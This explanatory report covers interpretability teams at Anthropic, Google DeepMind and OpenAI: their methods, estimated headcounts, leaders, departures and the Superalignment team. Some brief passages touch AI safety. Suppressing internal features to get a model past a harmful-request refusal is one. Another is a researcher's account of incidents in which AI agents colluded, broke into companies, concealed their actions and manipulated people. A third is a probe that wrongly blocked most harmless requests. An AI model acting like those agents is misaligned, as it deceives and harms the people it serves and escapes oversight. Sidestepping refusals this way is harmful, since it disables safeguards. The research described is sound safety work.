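# Interpretability teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI: their size, leadership and standing

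## What does an interpretability team do, and how can outsiders judge its size and standing?

Interpretability researchers study an AI model's internal computations, not only its outputs, to explain its behaviour. In the best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, they try to reverse-engineer a model into parts and steps a person can understand. Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and OpenAI (GPT) all employ people to do this work.

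Chris Olah led the early development of interpretability, first at Google and then at OpenAI. Olah, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they made the subject central to the company and shifted the research from image recognition to language models.

### Why developers cannot read their own models

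A language model is a network of simple units (neurons) joined by billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network does its task well. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but they don't choose what each weight ends up doing. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can find the line of code responsible, but engineers can read every weight in a language model without learning why it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives two reasons: each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs.

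Superposition is one likely reason that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. According to this hypothesis, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

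Asking a model how it reached an answer sometimes works, but its explanation can be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. They found that inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

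Some researchers study a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before its answer. OpenAI calls this chain-of-thought interpretability and considers it immediately useful but too brittle to rely on completely. The company says mechanistic work has so far been less useful but could eventually explain more.

### One harmful request, followed through the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example of what the work involves. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, the instruction "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". The model refuses because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. It will advertise either product alone, so neither word is enough to trigger the refusal.

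**Activations** are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. The model splits the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, *x*, for each token. Activations change with each request while the weights stay fixed, so activations are the natural place to look for information about this particular request.

A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers usually treat it as a direction, and the further the activations point that way, the more strongly the concept is present. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular dangers, and separate features that activate on many kinds of harmful request. Sharkey and colleagues note that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

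To find features without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers can train a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Its first layer turns *x* into a long list of strengths, *f*, most of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds the original numbers:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is one direction in the dictionary and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many features active together. On the bleach request, a good SAE might reduce thousands of numbers to a handful of entries that a person could label "cleaning products" or "toxic fumes". The labels come afterwards, from people or another AI model reading the texts that activate each entry. (Lindsey and colleagues actually used a relative of the SAE, a "cross-layer transcoder" with 30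 million features. It learns to reproduce the output of the model's internal layers, where an SAE copies the activations it receives.)

A **linear probe** starts from the other end. It is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property, such as harmful intent. Someone collects requests, labels them harmful or harmless, and fits a single list of weights, *w*, that separates the two groups. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline, the score for a request of *n* tokens is the average of *w*·*x* over all of them:

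score = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ

If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. This adds very little computation, since the model has to produce its activations anyway. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAEs at spotting harmful requests, and the probes did better.

But a probe returns only a number, with no explanation. Someone asking why bleach and ammonia should never be mixed uses much the same words as someone planning to mix them, so a probe can confuse the two. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests for this confusion with 70 harmful requests and 70 harmless ones on the same topics. On one Llama model, a probe using a threshold set on broader training data blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

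**Steering** means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. The researcher replaces the activation *x* with *x* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength of the change; a negative *α* suppresses the concept that *v* represents. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features on the path to the bleach refusal and could get the model past it. Such tests matter because a probe can detect a pattern that accompanies harmful requests but plays no part in the refusal. If suppressing the pattern changes the model's behaviour, there is much stronger evidence that the pattern helps cause it.

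A **circuit** is a set of connected internal parts that carry out one identifiable computation. Claude's refusals tend to open with "I apologize", so the researchers traced backwards from the "I". Roughly, features for specific dangers activate general harmful-request features, which activate refusal features, which make "I" the likely next word. The researchers suspect that the model learns about specific dangers during its first, broad round of training, and that later fine-tuning connects them to the general harmful-request features.

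This work is slow. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. OpenAI's sparse-circuits researchers instead trained models far smaller than the ones OpenAI sells, with nearly all the weights set to zero. In these models, they isolated a tiny circuit that closes a quotation in computer code with the right type of mark. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task without it.

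A team's output is partly papers and partly software for looking inside models. Some of it contributes more directly to safety work, such as alignment audits, which search a trained model for hidden or unwanted goals and behaviours. Amodei describes a rehearsal in which one group planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it, some of them with interpretability tools. Google DeepMind calls its approach of choosing problems by their safety value and measuring progress on concrete test tasks "pragmatic interpretability".

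### Counting the people

In the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies how many technical staff worked on each safety team, counting nobody twice. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for Safety Systems and Mia Glaese for Alignment, but gave no numbers. Anthropic listed interpretability alongside alignment science, its frontier red team and safeguards, also without numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+". Companies occasionally reveal figures, but these are of little use without a date and a definition of who was counted.

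Deciding what counts as interpretability work is the harder part of judging a team's size. OpenAI listed mechanistic and chain-of-thought interpretability as separate items, so a headcount for the company could cover either or both. At Anthropic, the work also involves other teams. Anthropic tells applicants for its Alignment Science team that they will often collaborate with Interpretability, and the interpretability team runs a project on model architectures with the people who do pretraining.

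Even researchers disagree about what counts as interpretability. In the discussion of the Google DeepMind results, Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued that a linear probe is not interpretability if its user only wants the classification and never uses the direction it found. Kramár and six colleagues list "Interpretability" among the keywords of their paper on probes, but whether all seven count as interpretability researchers depends on the definition.

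Job advertisements show an intent to hire, not how many people have been hired, and one advertisement can represent several posts or none. Anthropic describes its *Research Manager, Interpretability* listing as an "expression of interest" and states in it that the team has no open manager positions, although it is adding engineers and scientists. Someone counting vacancies by title on Anthropic's *Join our team* page could easily include it. The page also advertises fellowships, so they would have to decide whether to count fellows as staff.

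Author lists name individuals, but they don't establish who belongs to a team. The paper by Lindsey and colleagues lists 27 people, all under Anthropic's name, but they are contributors to one project. Some may come from other teams or have left since. A list can also miss team members, such as a manager who spends the year hiring and coaching or a researcher whose project failed. Adding lists together can count people twice. Callum McDougall appears on both Anthropic's 27-name paper and the Google DeepMind post by Smith and colleagues, which both came out in March 2025.

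Review papers are an even worse guide to team size. The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists 29 people from more than a dozen organisations, with three under Anthropic, two under Google DeepMind and none under OpenAI. Yet OpenAI put six names to its sparse-circuits work ten months later.

Press figures tend to cover more than interpretability. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading developers. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, her estimate was about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined. The figure also can't be used to size interpretability teams, because most safety staff don't do interpretability.

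### Judging their standing

Standing here means the priority a company gives a team, shown by its resources, its place in the organisation and its effect on decisions. Compute, the processing power available for training, running and studying models, is probably the most telling resource, because chips that a research team occupies can't train or serve a product. Interpretability can use a lot of compute. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an SAE, which covers one layer of a model, typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Companies seldom publish how they divide their chips among teams. OpenAI's pledge of compute to its Superalignment team was a rare exception, but a pledge doesn't show how much the team received.

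Public information about reporting lines gives only a rough indication of a team's standing. Anthropic's research page lists Interpretability as a separate team alongside Alignment and Societal Impacts. In its survey answer, OpenAI lists mechanistic interpretability among the subteams and projects under its safety leaders. This suggests that interpretability has a more prominent place at Anthropic, but neither document shows who sets the budget or whether an interpretability researcher can delay a release.

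Outsiders can check a team's progress against its public goals. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the target that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he risks some embarrassment if it is missed. In the same essay, he recruits researchers, urges rivals to spend more and argues for export controls on chips, so it would be naive to read the target purely as a research plan.

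Use of a team's work in products and release decisions is better evidence, since it has consequences outside the team. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now running in Gemini to catch misuse. The main public record for releases is the system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the company publishes with the model. A card can show that researchers studied the model's internals and what they found, but readers can rarely tell whether the company would have decided differently without that work.

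Hiring and outside spending are weaker signs of a team's size and standing. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* advertisement offers a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000, compared with $340,000 to $425,000 for the manager's role. Anthropic clearly values the skill if it is willing to pay a researcher more than a manager, but it may be paying the going rate for any good AI scientist. Amodei writes that Anthropic is also investing in interpretability startups. Such investment can extend an internal team's work or replace it, but it doesn't add to the team's headcount.

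Headcount can therefore be a poor guide to standing. A team may double in size and still become a smaller share of its company if the company triples. A handful of people can matter a great deal if their tool needs little enough compute to run on live traffic, and automation lets them do more. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to search for new probe designs, and it found one that outperformed their baselines.

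Anthropic has described interpretability as among its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments", one of several approaches it funds. A company could also staff a long-term bet like that generously and still rely on other tests when it decides whether to release a model. Outsiders form views even without staff numbers. The Future of Life Institute got none from Anthropic, and its index still advised the company to treat prevention as seriously as "interpretability/detection".

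## How many people work on interpretability at each company?

None of the three companies publishes a headcount for interpretability. The most useful evidence is from 2025 and is mostly names on papers. It suggests about 27 people at Anthropic, nine in Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and six on OpenAI's sparse-circuits project. The first two figures could easily be off by a third, and OpenAI's by more. No reliable figures exist for 2026, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both advertised interpretability work that year.

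Most of the larger numbers people cite cover everyone who works on AI safety, so they give only a rough idea of how big an interpretability team could be.

### Counting names on papers

The Anthropic figure of 27 is the number of people credited on the paper by Lindsey and colleagues, which traced Claude's refusal to advertise bleach and ammonia. The paper is suitable for this count because its subject is interpretability. Callum McDougall is also credited on two Google DeepMind posts from that year, so 26 may be more accurate.

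Another Anthropic-led paper from 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, has 35 authors, according to the list in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). They include Chris Olah, Joshua Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen, whose talks and interviews Anthropic recommends to job applicants as introductions to the interpretability team. But they also include Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who work on alignment more broadly. The author lists therefore give a range of 26 to 35, and the team's size is probably closer to the lower end.

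Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Google Deepmind* page lists who wrote two posts from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Eight people wrote the March 2025 post comparing probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs): Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy, Callum McDougall, Tom Lieberum, János Kramár, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda. Shah heads the company's whole safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), so seven is a fairer count of the interpretability team.

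*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published later that year, also had eight authors. Lieberum and Shah were no longer listed, and Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai were new. Six people signed both posts, and nine signed at least one, excluding Shah. That gives a range of six to nine people, with little sign of growth during the year.

Google DeepMind as a whole has more than nine people working on interpretability. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that Been Kim runs "one of the other DeepMind interpretability teams", which implies at least three teams. Kim wrote a 2025 paper with Nanda and three other people, none of whom signed either of the posts above.

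Counting authors across more papers would overstate the team's size, because some of them don't work for Google. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, wrote that around ten members of the safety team did substantial mentoring outside the company. Over a year they had supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

OpenAI's number is the least reliable. Its sparse-circuits work from November 2025 has six authors. That count excludes OpenAI's chain-of-thought researchers and anyone doing mechanistic work on another project, so it is best read as a minimum.

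### Estimates of whole safety teams

The most detailed outside count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimates the full-time staff of about 70 organisations working on technical AI safety. The estimates for September 2025 were 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess".

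McAleese explained in the comments that the estimate of 40 people at Anthropic covers teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, not just the interpretability team, even though the estimate is listed under "Interpretability". That total looks too low, because if about 27 of the 40 worked on interpretability, only 13 would be left for alignment science and everything else.

Other readers were also surprised by the low numbers. One noticed that McAleese had consistently revised the figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the true current totals might be 50% to 100% higher. That would give Anthropic 60 to 80 people.

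Six months later, Olson estimated in Bloomberg that the same three companies plus xAI had about 373 safety staff. McAleese's figures for the three add up to 85. Hiring can hardly explain a gap that large in half a year, so the two writers must have defined safety staff very differently.

A figure of 50 for Anthropic has spread widely, but the wiki that lists it marks it as an estimate with no published source. When people repeat the number without that label, readers can't tell it from a company statement.

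Google DeepMind has disclosed more about its safety team. In August 2024, the team reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked for the team's size, a member said that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range excluded people working on present-day safety and on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand deliberate attacks).

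Those growth rates compound to about 90% (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90), so the team would have had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023. McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put Google DeepMind at ten, after doubling an initial estimate of five. The 2025 estimate of 30 also looks out of date. It is at the bottom of the range the team itself gave a year earlier, and a commenter on the newer post put the team at 40 or more.

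These are the best growth figures for any of the three companies, but they cover the whole safety team, and interpretability may have grown faster or slower. McAleese's charts don't show how each team grew, because they apply each organisation's present staff numbers to every year since it was founded. That would give DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. McAleese agreed with a commenter that this was probably too high.

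OpenAI's safety team seems to have shrunk at some point. McAleese estimated that the company had ten safety researchers in 2022, a figure also revised up from five. In early 2025, Shah wrote that the size of OpenAI's team had "varied drastically" and had probably been similar to Google DeepMind's before people started to leave. If it once had 30 to 50 people, McAleese's later figure of 15 would mean that it had lost at least half. But this compares Shah's recollection of a rival's team with McAleese's guess. Shah also thought that Anthropic "likely" had a substantially larger safety team than Google DeepMind.

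*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability, one branch of the field, but does not break the figure down by company. According to the review, its compilers are not specialists in most of the areas it covers and spent only about two hours on each entry. The people listed under this approach include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the list does not appear to be limited to full-time staff.

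### The figures by date

In this table, "stated" means that the company or one of its employees gave the number, and "counted" means that the number comes from an author list.

| Date | Company | Figure | What it covers | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | All three | None | No reliable count | – |
| 2022 | Google DeepMind | 10 | Safety researchers | McAleese's 2022 post, estimated |
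| 2022 | OpenAI | 10 | Safety researchers | McAleese's 2022 post, estimated |
| 2022–2024 | Anthropic | None | No reliable count | – |
| Start of 2023 | Google DeepMind | 16–26 | AGI safety team | Calculated from the growth rates stated in 2024 |
| 2023–2024 | OpenAI | None | No reliable count | – |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | 30–50 | AGI safety team | *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, stated |
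| March 2025 | Anthropic | 27 | Authors of one interpretability paper | Lindsey and colleagues, counted |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 6–9 | Authors of two posts by one interpretability team, without Shah | Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, counted |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 40 | Technical safety staff | McAleese, estimated |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 30 | Technical safety staff | McAleese, estimated |
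| September 2025 | OpenAI | 15 | Technical safety staff | McAleese, estimated |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | 6 | Authors of the sparse-circuits work | OpenAI, counted |
| Undated | Anthropic | 50 | Unclear | Wiki, estimated with no published source |
| 2026 | All three | None | No reliable count | – |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave staff numbers for 2026 in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Anthropic's research pages show how many articles each team has published (35 for Interpretability, 50 for Alignment), but these counts are not a reliable guide to team size because a small team can publish a lot.

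### Interpretability as a share of all staff

Dividing these figures by each company's total staff gives only a rough comparison, because the totals are uncertain as well.

OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025. The sparse-circuits paper has six authors, who would make up 0.2% of that workforce. If all 15 people in McAleese's estimate worked on interpretability, the share would be 0.5%. It could be higher if McAleese missed people.

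EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Market Dynamics* puts Google DeepMind's AI staff at 3,000 to 5,000, without showing where the range comes from. Nine people would be 0.18% to 0.3% of that. Since the nine come from only one of the company's interpretability teams, the real share could well be twice as high.

Anthropic's total staff in March 2025 is too uncertain to give a single percentage. The 27 authors would be 2.7% of a company of 1,000 people, or about 1.4% of a company of 2,000. Anthropic's share was still almost certainly the largest of the three, because it would have needed 9,000 employees for 27 people to be only 0.3% of its staff. A year later, Olson estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had a little over 11,000 employees combined.

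By Olson's numbers, safety staff made up about 3.4% of all employees at the four companies. If Anthropic had 2,000 people or fewer in early 2025, at least 1.4% of its staff worked on interpretability. That is a large share by the industry's standards, though still a small part of the company.

### What job advertisements show

Anthropic has made the clearest statement about growth, describing its interpretability team as "fast-growing" in an expression-of-interest listing for managers. The listing directs applicants to research and engineering posts instead, which suggests that the team either already has enough managers for its new hires or is giving each manager more people to manage.

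The listing is undated, but it describes the circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 as the team's most recent work, so Anthropic probably wrote it in the months after they appeared. The phrase "quickly growing group" in the listing refers to the whole company, including its policy and business staff. The same sentence appears in another Anthropic advertisement for the team, so it is weak evidence about the interpretability team's own growth.

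At Google DeepMind, Shah's post from early 2025 described people as "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". None of the team's projects was short of compute at the time. Shah guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in compute. If that's right, headcount tells us more about this team's prospects than its share of the chips does. (Shah was recruiting at the time, and had every reason to make a new hire sound important.)

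The first batch of hiring in 2025 focused on engineers, and Shah didn't expect another public round that year. Google DeepMind also set up an applied interpretability group within Nanda's team to get methods based on model internals into products. The group was to start with two people, Arthur Conmy and one new hire.

Google DeepMind was recruiting again in 2026, when Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited applications across all of the safety team's areas in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes seven areas, including interpretability. Shah and Farquhar plan to extend interpretability methods to models that reason without a readable chain of thought. But they expect a growing share of the whole team's effort to go into putting research into practice, mainly through "deep alignment" (improving the values and behaviour of Gemini itself)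 and control (monitoring and restricting models that may be misaligned). Interpretability may therefore get fewer than one in seven of the new posts.

OpenAI is still recruiting for interpretability. The 886 jobs on its careers page include "Researcher, Alignment Interpretability", in San Francisco, and a research role on chain-of-thought monitorability, both in the Alignment team.

The rest of OpenAI may be growing much faster. The job board Simplify reposted an OpenAI interpretability advertisement, *Researcher*, with a note that the company planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Simplify gives no source for this, and the same page lists OpenAI's growth over the past year as 1%, so the 8,000 figure is uncertain. If OpenAI did reach 8,000, it would need 16 people on interpretability to keep the 0.2% share that six people represented in 2025.

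The advertised salary is $380,000 to $500,000 a year for a researcher with at least two years of research engineering experience. The work includes building infrastructure to study model internals at scale. Anthropic's range for an interpretability research scientist is $315,000 to $560,000.

Google's advertised pay is much lower. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertisement offers $174,000 to $253,000, plus equity. The salaries aren't directly comparable, because that job is on the wider safety team, where interpretability is only part of the work. Anthropic also grants equity on top of base pay, and none of these ranges includes its value, so the comparison is harder still.

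## Who has led the teams, and where did people go when they left?

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's seven founders, has been the leading figure in its interpretability research since the company began. The other two companies' teams have changed leaders. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, where Tom McGrath was one of the first leads, and Dan Mossing is the most recent known lead at OpenAI. The people whose departures are public have mostly stayed in the field, going to rival companies, the interpretability startup Goodfire, or METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

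| Company | Period | Who led | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018–2020 | Chris Olah | Well established |
| OpenAI | 2021–2024 | No single clear lead; William Saunders managed a team of four until February 2024 | Partial |
| OpenAI | By November 2025 | Dan Mossing | His own statement, undated |
| Anthropic | 2021 to at least spring 2026 | Olah as research lead, with several managers | Good for Olah; the managers' names are unclear |
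| Google DeepMind | Until about 2023 | Tom McGrath and others | Dates uncertain |
| Google DeepMind | From about 2023 | Neel Nanda | Good, though the handover date is uncertain |

### Anthropic

Amodei credits Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for understanding all the pieces of a neural network.

At Anthropic, leading the research and managing the researchers are separate jobs. In its listing for a research manager, Anthropic calls Olah "our research lead" and says the manager will work closely with "an individual contributor research lead", meaning one who does technical work and manages no staff. The manager handles hiring, careers and performance, and turns research ideas into goals the team can carry out.

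The team has also had more than one manager. An older advertisement, Anthropic's *Team Manager, Interpretability*, was for "one of the managers on the Interpretability team". Neither advertisement names the managers.

Anthropic was probably still calling Olah its research lead in spring 2026, since a job board's copy of its research-manager listing is dated 1 April of that year. The evidence is a little weak because the text seems to date from 2025 and may not have been updated.

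Two other people have led parts of the work. When Joshua Batson gave a Stanford lecture on the team's research in 2025, the host said he "leads the circuits effort". Batson trained in pure mathematics and previously worked on genomics and microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute. He was the contact author for the March 2025 paper on Claude's internal mechanisms. Jack Lindsey is listed as that paper's lead contributor.

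Lindsey has since become a spokesman for the whole team. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why the team had moved towards research that could soon help with safety work. Someone who announces such a change usually has some say in it, but the post doesn't give Lindsey's job title.

No public document names one person as the day-to-day head of Anthropic's team in 2026. Most likely, several managers run it while Olah, Batson and Lindsey share leadership of the research. The December post does not establish that Lindsey has replaced Olah.

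### Google DeepMind

McGrath helped found interpretability research at DeepMind and was one of its first leads. He later left and co-founded Goodfire in 2024, becoming its chief scientist.

Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic, where he co-wrote one of the team's early papers on language models. He then worked independently before joining Google DeepMind in 2023. He seems to have joined as a researcher and taken over as lead when his predecessor stepped down, so the company probably didn't hire him to run the team.

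He was still at Google DeepMind in October 2026, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and there is no sign that anyone has replaced him as lead. This succession covers only the mechanistic interpretability team, not others such as Been Kim's, which has a separate history.

### OpenAI

Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and moved to Anthropic. Shan Carter, who had worked on interpretability with him at OpenAI, also moved to Anthropic and contributed to its March 2025 paper. Nick Cammarata, another of their colleagues, stayed at OpenAI.

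The next few years are harder to follow because interpretability became part of OpenAI's alignment work and, from 2023, of its Superalignment team. In May 2023, ten OpenAI researchers, including Cammarata, Mossing, Jeff Wu, William Saunders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, published a method for getting GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in a smaller model. Leike and Sutskever would soon lead Superalignment together.

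Saunders went on to manage four people who studied features in language models, and resigned in February 2024. Leike and Sutskever resigned that May. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed Saunders under METR and Wu under Anthropic. Cammarata is now at Goodfire. Five of the six had left, and the sixth, Mossing, took charge of the team.

OpenAI kept some other experienced people. Leo Gao, also one of the ten, worked on the sparse-circuits project that OpenAI published in November 2025.

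Mossing writes "I lead the interpretability team at OpenAI" on his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He is a former neuroscientist and says he prefers simple, practical methods for making models safer. He was leading the team by the time the sparse-circuits work came out. The profile is undated, and nothing more recent confirms that he still has the job. He probably does, since there is no sign of a successor, but a change of team lead at a large company can easily go unreported.

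### Where people went, and why

Goodfire has attracted McGrath from Google DeepMind and Cammarata from OpenAI. Both still work on interpretability. People leave large companies to start or join small ones for many reasons, including money and the freedom to choose their own projects, so these moves don't show that either company was neglecting the subject.

Cammarata's departure from OpenAI does not show that he had lost hope of understanding networks. While there, he helped develop ways of examining single neurons, though he was pessimistic for a long time about understanding networks in detail. In October 2026 he published a 26,000-word post arguing that researchers had been misreading networks, and that networks may be easier to understand than most people think.

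Cammarata's main example is a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken this as a sign of hopeless complexity, but he says it detects a V shape found in both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports objections from Chris Potts of Stanford, who thinks the post is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

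According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI nevertheless held talks about an acquisition or a partnership with Goodfire, where former OpenAI employee Cammarata now works. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, the article reported. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of the outside groups that would assess OpenAI's models.

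Saunders said he left OpenAI because he didn't want to work for the AI equivalent of the Titanic's builders. He was criticizing how OpenAI handled risk in general, so we can't infer from this whether he thought his own team's research was working.

Josh Engels, who was on Nanda's team, is the most recent to leave, and his departure is the best explained. He signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 and helped write the paper on probes for Gemini. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026) identifies his team only as the AGI safety team, but that team includes the interpretability team.

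Engels left Google in late August, and his move to METR became news in mid-September. 凤凰网's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, summarises his post explaining the decision. Engels said he had liked working at Google DeepMind and had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI. He left because he thought the risks from advanced AI had become too high, with an alarming chance of immense harm in the next five years.

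Engels is most worried about AI systems that help build more capable successors, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to keep that process safe. His concern grew after recent incidents in which AI agents colluded with each other, broke into companies, concealed what they were doing and manipulated people. He is less concerned about the damage in each case than about the evidence that increasingly autonomous systems are unreliable.

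At METR, Engels plans to study why models become misaligned, whether existing safeguards are good enough, and whether the industry can solve the problem. His reported reasons for leaving don't include any complaint about interpretability or about Google DeepMind's turn to more practical work. They also don't include the change in leadership of Google's AI division a few weeks before he left.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same month, but his departure probably shouldn't be counted as another loss to interpretability. Although his name is on OpenAI's sparse-circuits paper, 凤凰网 describes his work at both OpenAI and Anthropic as pretraining research. He publicly objected that the leading companies were racing towards self-improving AI without adequate safeguards.

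People have also moved into the companies. Bilal Chughtai, for example, was at Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, when he and Lee Sharkey led the review of open problems in January 2025. By December he was signing posts as a member of Google DeepMind's team. Nanda's team could therefore recruit from the same small group of specialists as Goodfire and METR.

### What a leader's rank implies

Olah has by far the highest rank of the three leaders, even though he may manage nobody. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) reports that the seven founders, all former OpenAI employees, now lead the company. As a co-founder, Olah can tell Amodei directly if he thinks a model is unsafe or his team needs more chips. His wealth would also make it easier to resign in protest, though a great deal of his money depends on Anthropic's success.

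Nanda has to work through more people. His team is part of the AGI safety team under Rohin Shah, and there may be further managers between Shah and the head of Google DeepMind, who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A request from Nanda to Pichai would therefore pass through at least two other people. In 2024 the safety team named Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, as its executive sponsor, but a sponsor has many other concerns, whereas interpretability is Olah's own field.

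Google changed the top of this reporting line on 5 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over and reports directly to Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company.

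The announced changes were all well above Nanda's level, and nothing suggests that his team moved or that he stopped reporting through Shah. But Kavukcuoglu, who was already leading the development of Gemini 4, now heads the division. This could matter to a team that wants its tools built into Gemini, though there is no public evidence yet that it has mattered.

Mossing's position at OpenAI is the least clear. It is hard to judge his seniority from his title, "member of technical staff", because OpenAI gives it to a large share of its researchers. The company advertises its interpretability jobs within the Alignment team, which Mia Glaese leads, so he probably reports to her or to someone below her. If so, he would need to persuade at least one other manager before a request reached Altman.

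Senior leaders can get a hearing more easily, but a team that depends on one of them is in trouble if that person leaves. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, but the company still broke up the Superalignment team after he and Leike resigned. Anthropic's interpretability team has several experienced leaders besides Olah, so it would probably survive his departure, though it would lose its most direct route to the chief executive.

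## What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power?

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and pledged 20% of the computing power it then had to the team's research problem. Ten months later both of the team's leaders resigned, and the company disbanded it within days. According to people who knew the team's work, it never received anything close to 20%. The team's interpretability research continued after the breakup. OpenAI published a large interpretability paper three weeks later, and most of its authors are not among the people known to have left by the end of that summer.

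### What the team was for

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for solving how to align "superintelligence", or AI much smarter than people. The company thought such AI could arrive before 2030.

OpenAI's existing alignment methods relied on people to judge a model's answers. The company expected those methods to fail once models did work that people couldn't reliably check. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to run it on a large scale so that it could do much of the research.

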